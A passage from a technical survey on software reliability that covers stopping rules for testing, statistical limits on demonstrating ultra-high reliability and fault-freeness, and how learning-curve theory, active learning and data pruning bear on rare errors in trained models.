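- The growth model must predict fewer than one remaining failure, counting failures of every severity.
- The predicted time to the next failure must be longer than the mission.

For one release, he fitted his growth model to seven failures over 18 intervals of 30 days of continuous execution. It predicted the next failure in 3.87 intervals, or about 116 days, while a typical mission lasted eight days. But it also predicted 4.76 remaining failures, so the release failed the first condition. After 34 more intervals, nearly three years of execution, the predicted number of remaining failures would fall to 0.60.

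If the number of remaining failures follows a Poisson distribution, an expected 0.60 failures still means a 45% chance that at least one remains. The growth model predicted 0.95 remaining failures for another release after 20 intervals, just under the limit of one, and one more failure appeared almost 44 intervals later. The formula for the time to the next failure also has no solution when the predicted number of remaining failures is below one, so once a release meets the first condition, the second cannot be calculated.

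Schneidewind could check 18 of his predictions against later records from four releases, and their average error was 23%. None of the failures after delivery was in the most severe category. But this is a small test, with only 7 to 14 failures per release.

### When a program fails its acceptance test

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked on a case in which a utility company offered to test the main protection software of a nuclear reactor. The software had to have a failure probability, p, below 10⁻³ per demand. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after n successful demands the probability that p is above the limit is

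(1 − 0.001)^(n+1)

Suppose safety-critical software must have a probability of failure per demand below 1 in 1,000, and all possible values are considered equally likely before testing. After 4,602 demands without a failure, the chance that the software misses this target is below 1%, so it passes. If it fails earlier, programmers have to fix the fault, because a regulator won't license safety-critical software with a known fault. The testers must then decide how long the next test should be.

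One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the test. The regulator considered this cautious because it gives no credit for successes before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself. A system with p exactly at the limit passes 1% of such tests, so it will eventually pass if the company keeps trying. Littlewood and Wright instead count all demands and failures since testing began:

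| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Total demands for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

To meet the 99% confidence requirement, a program that fails on its first demand must then handle 6,634 more without failure. One that fails on demand 1,000 needs another 5,635. One that fails on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, needs only 2,033 more, less than half the length of that test.

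Littlewood and Wright prefer the requirement in the last column because it directly concerns future operation. Being 99% confident that p is below 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, possibly as high as 1, and the confidence level doesn't show how bad those cases are. A forecast of failure-free operation takes those cases into account. Under this requirement, every failure makes the next test longer than the previous one. Even after a failure on demand 4,602, the program must handle another 4,627. The total roughly doubles because the expected value of p after j failures in N demands is (j + 1)/(N + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so N must roughly double to keep the expected value the same.

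For software that runs continuously, the corresponding totals in hours are almost the same. The first test lasts 4,605 hours, and one failure raises the total to 6,638 or 9,234 hours, depending on the requirement. All these tests take far longer when the target failure rate is lower.

Littlewood and Wright don't assume that repairing a fault makes the program more reliable, because the fault may have contributed almost nothing to the failure rate. But they also don't allow for a repair that makes the program worse, and they acknowledge that their rules are not conservative enough in this respect.

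### The chance that the next input reveals something new

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, predicts new discoveries without a growth model. If testers have run n inputs and f₁ kinds of behaviour have occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next input shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

For example, suppose that 20 inputs follow six paths through a program:

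| Path | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Paths D, E and F each occurred once, so the next input has an estimated 3/20, or 15%, chance of following a new path. This estimate comes from setting aside each of the 20 inputs in turn and checking whether its path appears among the other 19. The path is missing only for the three inputs that followed D, E and F. The next input is in much the same position as the one set aside.

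The estimate also works for failure rates. If testers leave faults unrepaired and record every repeat, fault i causes exactly one failure in t hours with probability λᵢte^(−λᵢt). Dividing the expected number of such faults by t gives Σλᵢe^(−λᵢt), which is Miller's formula for the failure rate that would remain after perfect repair. If programmers repair each fault immediately, every fault found appears exactly once, so the estimate equals the average failure rate so far, which is too high for an improving program.

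In fuzzing, a tester can count each path and each distinct crash as a kind of behaviour. The chance that the next input produces a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once divided by the number of inputs run. Every new crash is a new kind, so this estimate is also an approximate upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. If a fuzzer has run a billion inputs and 20 kinds have occurred exactly once, the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per input. At 1,000 inputs per second, the fuzzer should find a new kind about every 14 hours, and its owner can decide whether that is worth the machine time.

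The estimate assumes that inputs come independently from the same distribution. Coverage-guided fuzzers break this assumption, since their new inputs depend on earlier ones. The estimate also describes the fuzzer's inputs, which may be very unlike those of real users. And if no kind has occurred exactly once, the estimated chance of finding a new kind is zero, although rare kinds may still be undiscovered.

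### Unknown costs, deadlines and patches

Barendregt and van Pul (1995), in *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model*, observe that decisions to stop testing rarely rest on reliability alone and more often involve costs. Nagaraju and Fiondella, however, find that most published formulas for the best release time are unused or untested. One difficulty is that the costs are hard to estimate. Dalal and Mallows note in *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) that the cost of testing may include a lost business opportunity, and the cost of release may include customer dissatisfaction. They recommend plotting the stopping rule for several possible costs. In their first example, if the saving per fault could be anywhere from 5 to 50, the best release time ranges from 161 to 391 hours.

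The person who chooses the release date may not bear all the costs. Suppose each fault left in the program costs the developer 11 and its customers another 1,089. The developer's own cost is lowest if testing stops after 230 hours, but the combined cost is lowest at 700 hours. Stopping at 230 hours instead of 700 saves the developer about 370 and raises the combined cost by more than 10,000. Warranties and legal liability can reduce this gap by making the developer pay for more of the damage.

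Missing a deadline adds a cost all at once instead of hour by hour. Van Pul notes that testing can take more than a third of total development time and that a competitor may release a similar product first. In the first example, stopping at hour 150 would leave 22 faults and cost 43 more than the optimum. If missing a deadline at that hour would cost more than 43, the developer should release on time. If c₂ were 1,100, the penalty would have to exceed about 23,900 to justify releasing then.

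Being able to patch software after release lowers c₂, which justifies an earlier release. The formula counts the cost of each remaining fault only once, as if every user received the repair after the first failure. If 1,000 copies are running and a fault causes 0.01 failures per hour in each, it causes 240 failures every day until it is patched. The speed of patching therefore matters as much as the cost of writing the fix. *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time* describes a model for choosing the release and patch dates together, including the cost of a warranty.

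Sending out a separate patch for every fault is expensive too. *Optimal Maintenance Schedules of Computer Software* (Wee, 1990) calculates when to carry out maintenance by weighing the cost of each round against the damage from failures between rounds. It may be best not to patch very rare faults at all, as Adams concluded for most of IBM's customers. Patches can't undo an injury that a failure has already caused, so they reduce c₂ much less for safety-critical software.

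## Statistical limits on demonstrating ultra-high reliability

A program with no faults has a failure rate of zero, but a year of testing cannot reliably distinguish it from a program that fails once a century. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, therefore separates the reliability that engineers achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system enters service. The limits below apply to the reliability they can demonstrate.

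### The failure-free hours needed

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. If a program's failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, it survives t hours with probability e^(−t/10⁹). For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the test must be so long that a program at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05, so t = 10⁹ × ln 20, or about 3 × 10⁹ hours

According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), testers need 3 × 10ˣ failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻ˣ per hour, and 4.6 × 10ˣ hours for 99% confidence.

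| Failures per hour | Test for 95% confidence, one copy | The same test on 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing many copies of a system at once divides the calendar time by the number of copies, but Butler and Finelli think such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten. A single failure while testing for a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would raise the total test time required from 3 to 4.7 billion hours, even if nobody repaired the fault.

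Ladkin and Littlewood add that the arithmetic holds only if the failure rate is constant, testers detect every failure, and future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination does not appear in the service log because nobody used the mode in normal operation. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software fails each time, despite its perfect record. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

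### Starting from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a program keeps working by treating its unknown failure rate, λ, as a random quantity. Suppose that every value of λ is equally plausible before the test. After t₀ hours without failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over all values gives

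P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. If t₀ is 1,000, its chance of running for another 10,000 hours without failure is 9%. Its chance of failing in the next hour is 1/(t₀ + 1), so getting that chance down to 10⁻⁹ takes about a billion failure-free hours.

An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more. In the simplest version of the calculation, prior belief counts as b extra hours of failure-free testing, so the probability of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure becomes (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). To claim an even chance of surviving a million hours after a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours, the assessor needs a b of 999,000. Almost all the support for the claim must therefore come from what the assessor believed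 before the test.

### Extrapolating from earlier repairs

A growth model also takes account of the failures and repairs before the final version, so it might shorten the test. Butler and Finelli calculated by how much, using the lines that Nagel and Skrivan had fitted to their repeated-run data. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission with ten inputs per second. Ten hours contain 360,000 inputs, so the limit per input is

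10⁻⁹/360,000 = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵

For program A1, the fitted line predicts that the failure rate before the n-th repair is e^(0.2358 − 1.415n) per input. The predicted rate is 9.38 × 10⁻¹⁵ before the 23rd repair and 2.28 × 10⁻¹⁵ after it, so testers must find and remove 23 faults. The 23rd fault takes an average of 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs to appear, or about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Finding the other 22 faults adds another 110,000 years.

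Butler and Finelli repeated the calculation for all six programs in the 1982 study, and again for a slower system that testers can run faster than real time:

| Program | Each repair divides the failure rate by | Faults to remove | Years to find the last | Years to find the last, slow system with accelerated testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.1 | 23 | 340,000 | 42 |
| B1 | 3.8 | 25 | 330,000 | 66 |
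| A2 | 7.4 | 17 | 150,000 | 31 |
| B2 | 37 | 9 | 45,000 | 19 |
| A3 | 1.7 | 58 | 680,000 | 66 |
| B3 | 3.7 | 25 | 530,000 | 32 |

Faster improvement helps only to a limited extent. Before the last repair, the failure rate exceeds the limit by at most the factor that one repair removes. The wait for the last fault is therefore shorter than the required MTTF of 1.14 million years by at most that factor. The reduction in the wait ranges from a factor of 1.7 for A3 to 25 for B2.

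These figures also assume that the straight line continues. For A1, it must extend more than eleven powers of ten below the lowest measured rate, although similar lines often failed to predict even the next repair.

In the accelerated case, the system receives one input per minute, must have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and runs 1,000 times faster in testing than in use. Systems that receive inputs less often are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a program whose failure rate is exactly at the limit for a ten-hour mission fails after an average of 1.3 years of testing. But an aircraft's flight controls need at least ten inputs per second, and systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one.

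### Several versions of the same program

Engineers reach very low rates of hardware failure by combining components that fail independently. Design diversity applies this idea to software. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each fails on a fraction p of inputs, independently of the others, the probability is

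3p² − 2p³, or about 3p²

If three versions fail independently and receive one input per second, testers need to demonstrate only one failure per million inputs for each version (p = 10⁻⁶) to infer a system failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli note that without independence, the same three versions could have a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than independence predicts. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains another, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are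 hard, and that each of two versions fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would predict a joint failure once in a million inputs. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 inputs, which is still ten times better than one version alone.

The benefit of voting among several versions is therefore real but hard to measure. If any two versions fail together, the vote can fail, so the rate of joint failures must be below the target failure rate. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and versions fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A test lasting 100 years would probably produce no joint failure. Concluding from this that the versions fail independently would give a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is over 300 times too low.

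### Process, proof and combined evidence

A company might argue that its method has always produced sufficiently reliable programs. Starting from ignorance about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next program also succeeds, after n successes in n projects, at

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If every past project met its reliability target, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next project a 92% probability of meeting its own after ten successes, and 99% after 98. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even one success is hard to establish, because someone has to observe the program for billions of hours. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between software projects.

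If a proof or its specification turns out to be wrong, the assessor knows nothing about the failure rate. In their newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Combining past successes with failure-free testing helps, but not enough. Suppose ten past successes make an assessor 92% sure that a new program meets the 10⁻⁹ target, and the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failure. A program with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would have a 99% chance of passing the same test, so the result barely reduces the assessor's remaining 8% doubt.

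Another approach is to change a trusted product in small steps and leave each version in service long enough to build up an operating record. This works for some hardware, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of a large program can stop improving after many fixes, because the next fix is as likely to make it worse as better.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts can rarely describe their beliefs about a failure probability in full, and may say only that they are 99% sure it is below some value. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate what can be concluded from such a statement under the most pessimistic assumptions about the rest of the expert's beliefs.

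Suppose an expert claims that a program's probability of failure per demand is below y, and gives probability x that this claim is wrong. In the worst case, as for a program that replaces an old one, the probability of failure per demand is y if the claim is right and 1 if it is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy.

An expert's doubt x that a claim is true limits the failure probability it can support as much as the claimed bound y does. To support a failure probability of 10⁻³, an expert has to be 99.91% sure that the true value is below 10⁻⁴. To support 10⁻⁹, the doubt has to be smaller than one in a billion.

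Testing soon rules out the most extreme possibilities, since a program that always fails can't pass even one demand. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The failure probability that Bishop and colleagues can claim then falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 demands without failure. In the new worst case, a bad program fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed the test. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit of 1/(et) for a single fault comes from the same trade-off. Here, the expert's doubt x (0.01 in this example) adds roughly x/(en) to the claimed failure probability after n demands without failure.

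If an expert were 99% sure that a program's probability of failure per demand was no higher than 10⁻⁹, then after 3.7 million failure-free demands the remaining doubt would add 10⁻⁹ to the expected probability of failure. Without that initial belief, reaching 99% confidence in the same bound would take 4.6 billion failure-free demands. The thousandfold reduction in testing comes from the expert's belief, which still needs to be justified. More testing can't take the claim below 10⁻⁹, because the expert hasn't said how the probabilities below that value are distributed.

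### The chance that a program has no faults

That last restriction disappears if the expert gives the program some chance, however small, of being free of faults. Bishop and colleagues show that a long enough run without failure then supports any claim. They think experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple program is free of faults than whether a complex one has a tiny failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini agree that careful development and proof are evidence that a program is free of faults, because both are meant to prevent or remove faults altogether.

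Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults. The chance that it never fails is then at least 90%, however long people use it. A program known to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about the same chance of getting through a fleet's lifetime of 100 million hours without failure. The two claims differ in the other 10% of cases, because a program that does have faults might fail often.

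Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine the probability of having no faults with evidence about the failure rate. A simple calculation shows why the combination helps. With 90% confidence that there are no faults and t₀ hours without failure, the worst possibility is that a faulty program has a 49% chance of surviving each period of t₀ hours. The chance of surviving another such period is then

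(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49²)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) = 0.97

compared with 0.5 from ignorance.

The 90% is harder to justify. At Praxis's best published density of 0.04 defects per KLOC, a program of 2,500 lines would average 0.1 defects and have a 90% chance of having none. A program of 100,000 lines would average four defects and have a 2% chance of having none. These figures omit undiscovered defects, but many defects would never cause a dangerous failure. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed testing the theory by experiment.

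Littlewood and Rushby apply the idea to systems with two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults. Channel B is simple enough that it may have none. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a demand and pB the probability that B has a fault. In the worst case, a faulty B fails on every demand on which A fails, so

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ pA × pB

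We can multiply pA and pB because, for given values of each, whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. If pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻², the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most one in a million. Showing this directly with 99% confidence would take 4.6 million failure-free demands. The Sizewell B nuclear plant has this layout, with a main protection system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

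Assessors have to estimate both the probability that channel A fails on demand and the probability that channel B has faults. Their doubts about the two channels may be linked, for example if one misunderstanding of the plant could affect both. Very low targets also remain out of reach. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand. If channel A achieves 10⁻⁴, the assessor would have to be 99.999% sure that channel B has no faults.

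### Systems that proved reliable in service

Some complex systems have proved very reliable. Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Airbus flight control systems use diverse software, and Littlewood and Rushby report that it has apparently had no critical failure in a huge amount of flying. A software flaw contributed to an Airbus A330 accident in 2008, but the flaw was in the processing of sensor data, which had no diverse backup.

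Littlewood accepts that the safety records of recent civil aircraft vindicate the claims engineers made before they entered service. Competent engineers can therefore judge reliability well without a statistical demonstration. But he points out that equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket, and nobody can tell in advance which judgements to trust. Service records are also limited as statistical evidence, since a hundred million hours without a critical failure give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

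In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini still thought their basic message was valid, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They thought the main doubt about such tests was now whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. If they rewrote the original paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor is in a claim.

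### Where measurement is practical

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can still be usefully measured despite these limits. Ashmore built an automated system that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service. A 32-core computer can therefore run 4.61 million tests, enough for 99% confidence in a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ per demand, in under eight minutes. If the input consists of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, there are 2²⁷ possible inputs, and the same computer can test them all in about four hours. Testing every input leaves no statistical uncertainty about the algorithm's answers, provided that its output depends only on the current input and the checking program is correct.

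He also shows that even a rough estimate can change a design decision. Suppose a system fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Safety analysts sometimes give software an absurdly low figure such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the main risk. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence), so they deserve attention first.

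Software that runs continuously is much harder to test. At ten inputs per second, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per input. Even if each input were independent of the last, Ashmore's 32 cores would need about 500 years to demonstrate this rate with 99% confidence. The behavior of real-time programs often depends on earlier inputs too, so testers have to run long sequences. Ashmore concedes that even a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would require millions of hours of testing, which is barely plausible. He suggests that if the program only monitors a system, testers may be able to try every input that should trigger a safe shutdown.

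## Machine-learning theory and experiments on rare errors

The limits on demonstrating ultra-high reliability depend only on the record of failures, so they apply to trained models as well as to written programs. But trained models are repaired differently, by retraining them on labelled examples (inputs paired with their correct answers). The simplest theory of how retraining lowers the error rate treats kinds of input the way software reliability growth models treat faults.

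### A learner that only memorises

Suppose that inputs come in distinct kinds, and that kind k makes up a fraction pₖ of them. A very simple learner stores every training example. It answers correctly if it has stored an example of the same kind, and otherwise it gets the answer wrong. Kind k is missing from n random examples with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, and the next input belongs to kind k with probability pₖ. The expected error per input is therefore

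error(n) = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ ≈ Σ pₖe^(−pₖn)

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied this sum as a possible explanation for the error curves of neural networks. The sum has the same form as Miller's formula for a program under repair, with examples in place of hours and the first example of each kind acting as a perfect repair. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit also applies, so after n examples no single kind can contribute more than about 1/(en) to the error.

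Unlike a program, which usually handles most inputs correctly before testing begins, the learner starts by getting everything wrong. Its frequencies pₖ therefore add up to 1, while the program's per-fault rates add up to a small number.

If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, the error falls as e^(−n/1,000), like the failure rate in the Goel-Okumoto growth model. Natural data often have a few common kinds and a great many rare ones. A Zipf distribution describes this pattern:

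pₖ = ck^(−(1+α)), where α > 0

After n examples, the learner has probably seen the kinds with frequencies above 1/n. These are roughly the first K kinds, where cK^(−(1+α)) = 1/n, so K grows as n^(1/(1+α)). The kinds beyond K have a combined frequency of about (c/α)K^(−α). Substituting for K gives

error(n) ∝ n^(−α/(1+α))

A tenfold cut in error therefore takes 10^(1+1/α) times as much data, which is 100 times for α = 1 and 1,000 times for α = 0.5. Calculating the constants as well gives these error rates:

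| Training examples | 1,000 equal kinds | Zipf, α = 1 | Zipf, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 6.9% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.69% | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 0.07% | 0.94% |

The Zipf curves follow Duane's power law with b = 1/(1 + α), so α = 1 corresponds to b = 1/2. The effort factor, here the number of examples multiplied by the error, rises from 6.9 after 100 examples to about 690 after a million. Most of the errors that remain after a million examples come from many kinds of input that each make up less than a millionth of the total.

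If each kind is instead a fixed fraction as common as the one before it, like the faults in the Siemens projects, Hutter finds that the error falls as 1/n. If the number of kinds is finite, the error eventually falls exponentially, though perhaps only after a very long time. He checked this on the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of which appear only once. A power law fitted the calculated error reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster because the list of words was finite.

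### How real learners differ

Hutter concedes that his learner is totally unrealistic as a description of a neural network. Real networks generalise, so they get many unfamiliar inputs right, and they sometimes get familiar ones wrong. *To Label or Not to Label* (2025) separates the two cases by writing accuracy as

P × A₁ + (1 − P) × A₂

where P is the share of inputs that resemble a training example, A₁ is the accuracy on those inputs and A₂ is the accuracy on the rest. Suppose that A₁ is 100% and A₂ is 90%. The error is then a tenth of the memorising learner's, which for α = 1 is worth as much as 100 times more data. But if A₂ stays constant, the error still falls in the same proportion as examples accumulate.

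Networks also tend to need more than one example. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replace kinds of input with separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and assume that a network learns a skill after τ relevant examples. After n examples, the rarest skill learned has frequency τ/n instead of 1/n. The exponent is still α/(1 + α), but if τ is 100, reaching a given error takes about 100 times as much data.

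They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to report whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with α = 0.4, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average error across all subtasks fell smoothly, in line with the predicted power law. With α = 0.4, cutting the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as much data.

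The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If each prediction depended on one skill, performance on each token should improve suddenly at one model size. On most tokens it improved at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute or that learning is gradual. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with the predicted −1.08. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with training steps.

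Rare kinds may not explain the learning curve for language. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) uses artificial data generated from layered grammars, in which rules expand a label into symbols and those symbols into further symbols. Some rules were much rarer than others. Deep networks that classified the sequences followed the α/(1 + α) law only after a long initial phase. The length of this phase depends on the grammar. With two layers, it is around 600 examples for 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol, or 10,000 for 100 of each. For next-token prediction, the layered structure determined the exponent, and the frequencies of rare rules affected only the details of the curve.

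The shape of an error curve is not enough to identify its cause. Novikov (2026) reports in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that researchers had derived the same formula for debugging, assembly and repair work, independently of neural network theory. He shows that a mixture of learning rates with a gamma distribution, like the fault rates in Littlewood's growth model, also gives a power law. He also considers a learner that masters a kind of input with probability w when that kind appears, and forgets it with probability u. Its error levels off at u/(w + u) however many examples it sees.

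Reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat an object missing from the training data as outside the system's intended operating environment. By that definition the memorising learner is perfectly reliable, even though its users would still get wrong answers about such objects.

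### Fewer labels, but just as many inputs to search

In targeted data collection, engineers label examples like the model's past errors instead of random ones. The memorising learner shows how much labelling this could save. With α = 1, a million random inputs contain about 1,400 different kinds. An engineer who could recognise each new kind would label one input of each and reach the same 0.07% error as by labelling all million.

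With perfect selection, cutting the error by another factor of ten would take 14,000 labels instead of 100 million, but finding those 14,000 useful inputs would mean searching through 100 million. In general, a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/α) times as many labels with perfect selection, rather than 10^(1+1/α) times as many, while the number of inputs to search is the same either way. Labels correspond to repairs and inputs to hours of testing, so selection saves repair work without shortening the wait for rare failures. It helps most where inputs are easy to collect, as they may be for companies that gather data from operating fleets.

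In this ideal case, the advantage over random labelling grows with the data, from about 70-fold after 10,000 inputs to 700-fold after a million. In experiments with real selection rules, the advantage has often shrunk as the data grew.

### Active learning and rare classes

In active learning, people label data in rounds, and the current model helps choose which inputs they label next. A common rule picks the inputs the model is least certain about. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) compared several rules on text, tabular and image data. Each round added 100 labels in the text and tabular tests, which included 20 Newsgroups and the speech data set ISOLET. On ISOLET, accuracy differed most between rules in the early and middle rounds, then converged. On images, the rules designed to pick varied or informative examples had modest but consistent early gains,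 which faded as the labelled set grew.

Some of this convergence is inevitable because the pool of unlabelled data is finite. Once most of it has been labelled, all the rules have selected nearly the same examples. A rule that saves half the labels early on may therefore save almost none by the end, even if it is good at finding unfamiliar inputs.

Selection can help more when the relevant classes are rare. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) used pools of images in which only some classes mattered. In one pool, random selection collected 31 examples of those classes, while the most productive selection rule collected 493, or 16 times as many. Cluster Margin, an established rule, collected 32. In a second pool, random selection collected 609 and the most productive rule collected 2,231, or 3.7 times as many. The rule that collected the largest number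 of relevant examples did not produce the most accurate classifier, so these counts can overstate how much targeted selection improves reliability.

*Greedy Volume Maximization of Gradient Embeddings for Long-Tailed Frame-Level Bioacoustic Active Learning* (2026) also reports uneven results, in a search for rare animal calls. A rule based on disagreement between predictions raised the share of one rare call type 14-fold and another 10-fold, but a third only 1.8-fold. Another rule raised the third 2.5-fold. The best rule overall selected about 497 recording segments with at least one rare call and reached an average precision of 64.3% across call types, only 1.1 points more than the next-best rule. The results may be uneven because disagreement cannot reveal a call that every version of the model misclassifies in the same way. An engineer who relied on such a rule could fix two rare errors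 quickly but make little progress on the third.

### Keeping or generating the hard examples

Data pruning discards the least useful examples from a large dataset before training. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that good pruning could turn the power-law decline in error into an exponential one. Their theory concerns a simple classifier that divides inputs into two groups with a flat boundary. Examples near the boundary are hard and informative, while those far from it are mostly redundant.

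If engineers always keep the same fraction of examples, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the old power law. The exponential decline continues only if they keep a smaller fraction as the dataset grows and measure the examples' difficulty accurately. If the boundary used to score examples is 10 degrees away from the true one, there is eventually no benefit in keeping less than 24% of the data. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. With an imperfect score, engineers can therefore save a fixed share of the data, but each further tenfold reduction in error still requires multiplying the data by the same factor as before.

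Sorscher and colleagues beat the power law in tests on house numbers, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on the roughly 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. On ImageNet, though, even with the best difficulty scores, they could discard only about 20% of the images with little loss of accuracy. Keeping the hardest examples made results worse when there was little data to start with. Discarding images by any of the scores they tried also made the classes less balanced, which they had to correct by hand. A method that finds difficult images can therefore leave some rare classes with even fewer examples.

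Later studies disagree about how much data pruning helps. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) found that most methods that score individual examples do worse than random selection when engineers keep 30% of the data or less. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) is more favourable and reports that a well-chosen subset can improve the exponent of the power law, although easy examples work better when most of the data is discarded. On ImageNet, *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) found that many recent methods for compressing data sets did not beat random selection, but pruning methods from several years earlier did.

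The comparison in *Partial Forward Blocking* (2025) shows how small the gain can be. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images:

| Images kept | Random selection | An earlier pruning method | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 0.3 |
| 25,000 | 93.3% | 93.8% | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 90.2% | 90.8% | 0.6 |
| 50,000 (all) | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0 |

With 25,000 images, matching the half-point gain with random selection would take about 4,000 more images. The gain shrinks as the selected set grows, as it does in active learning.

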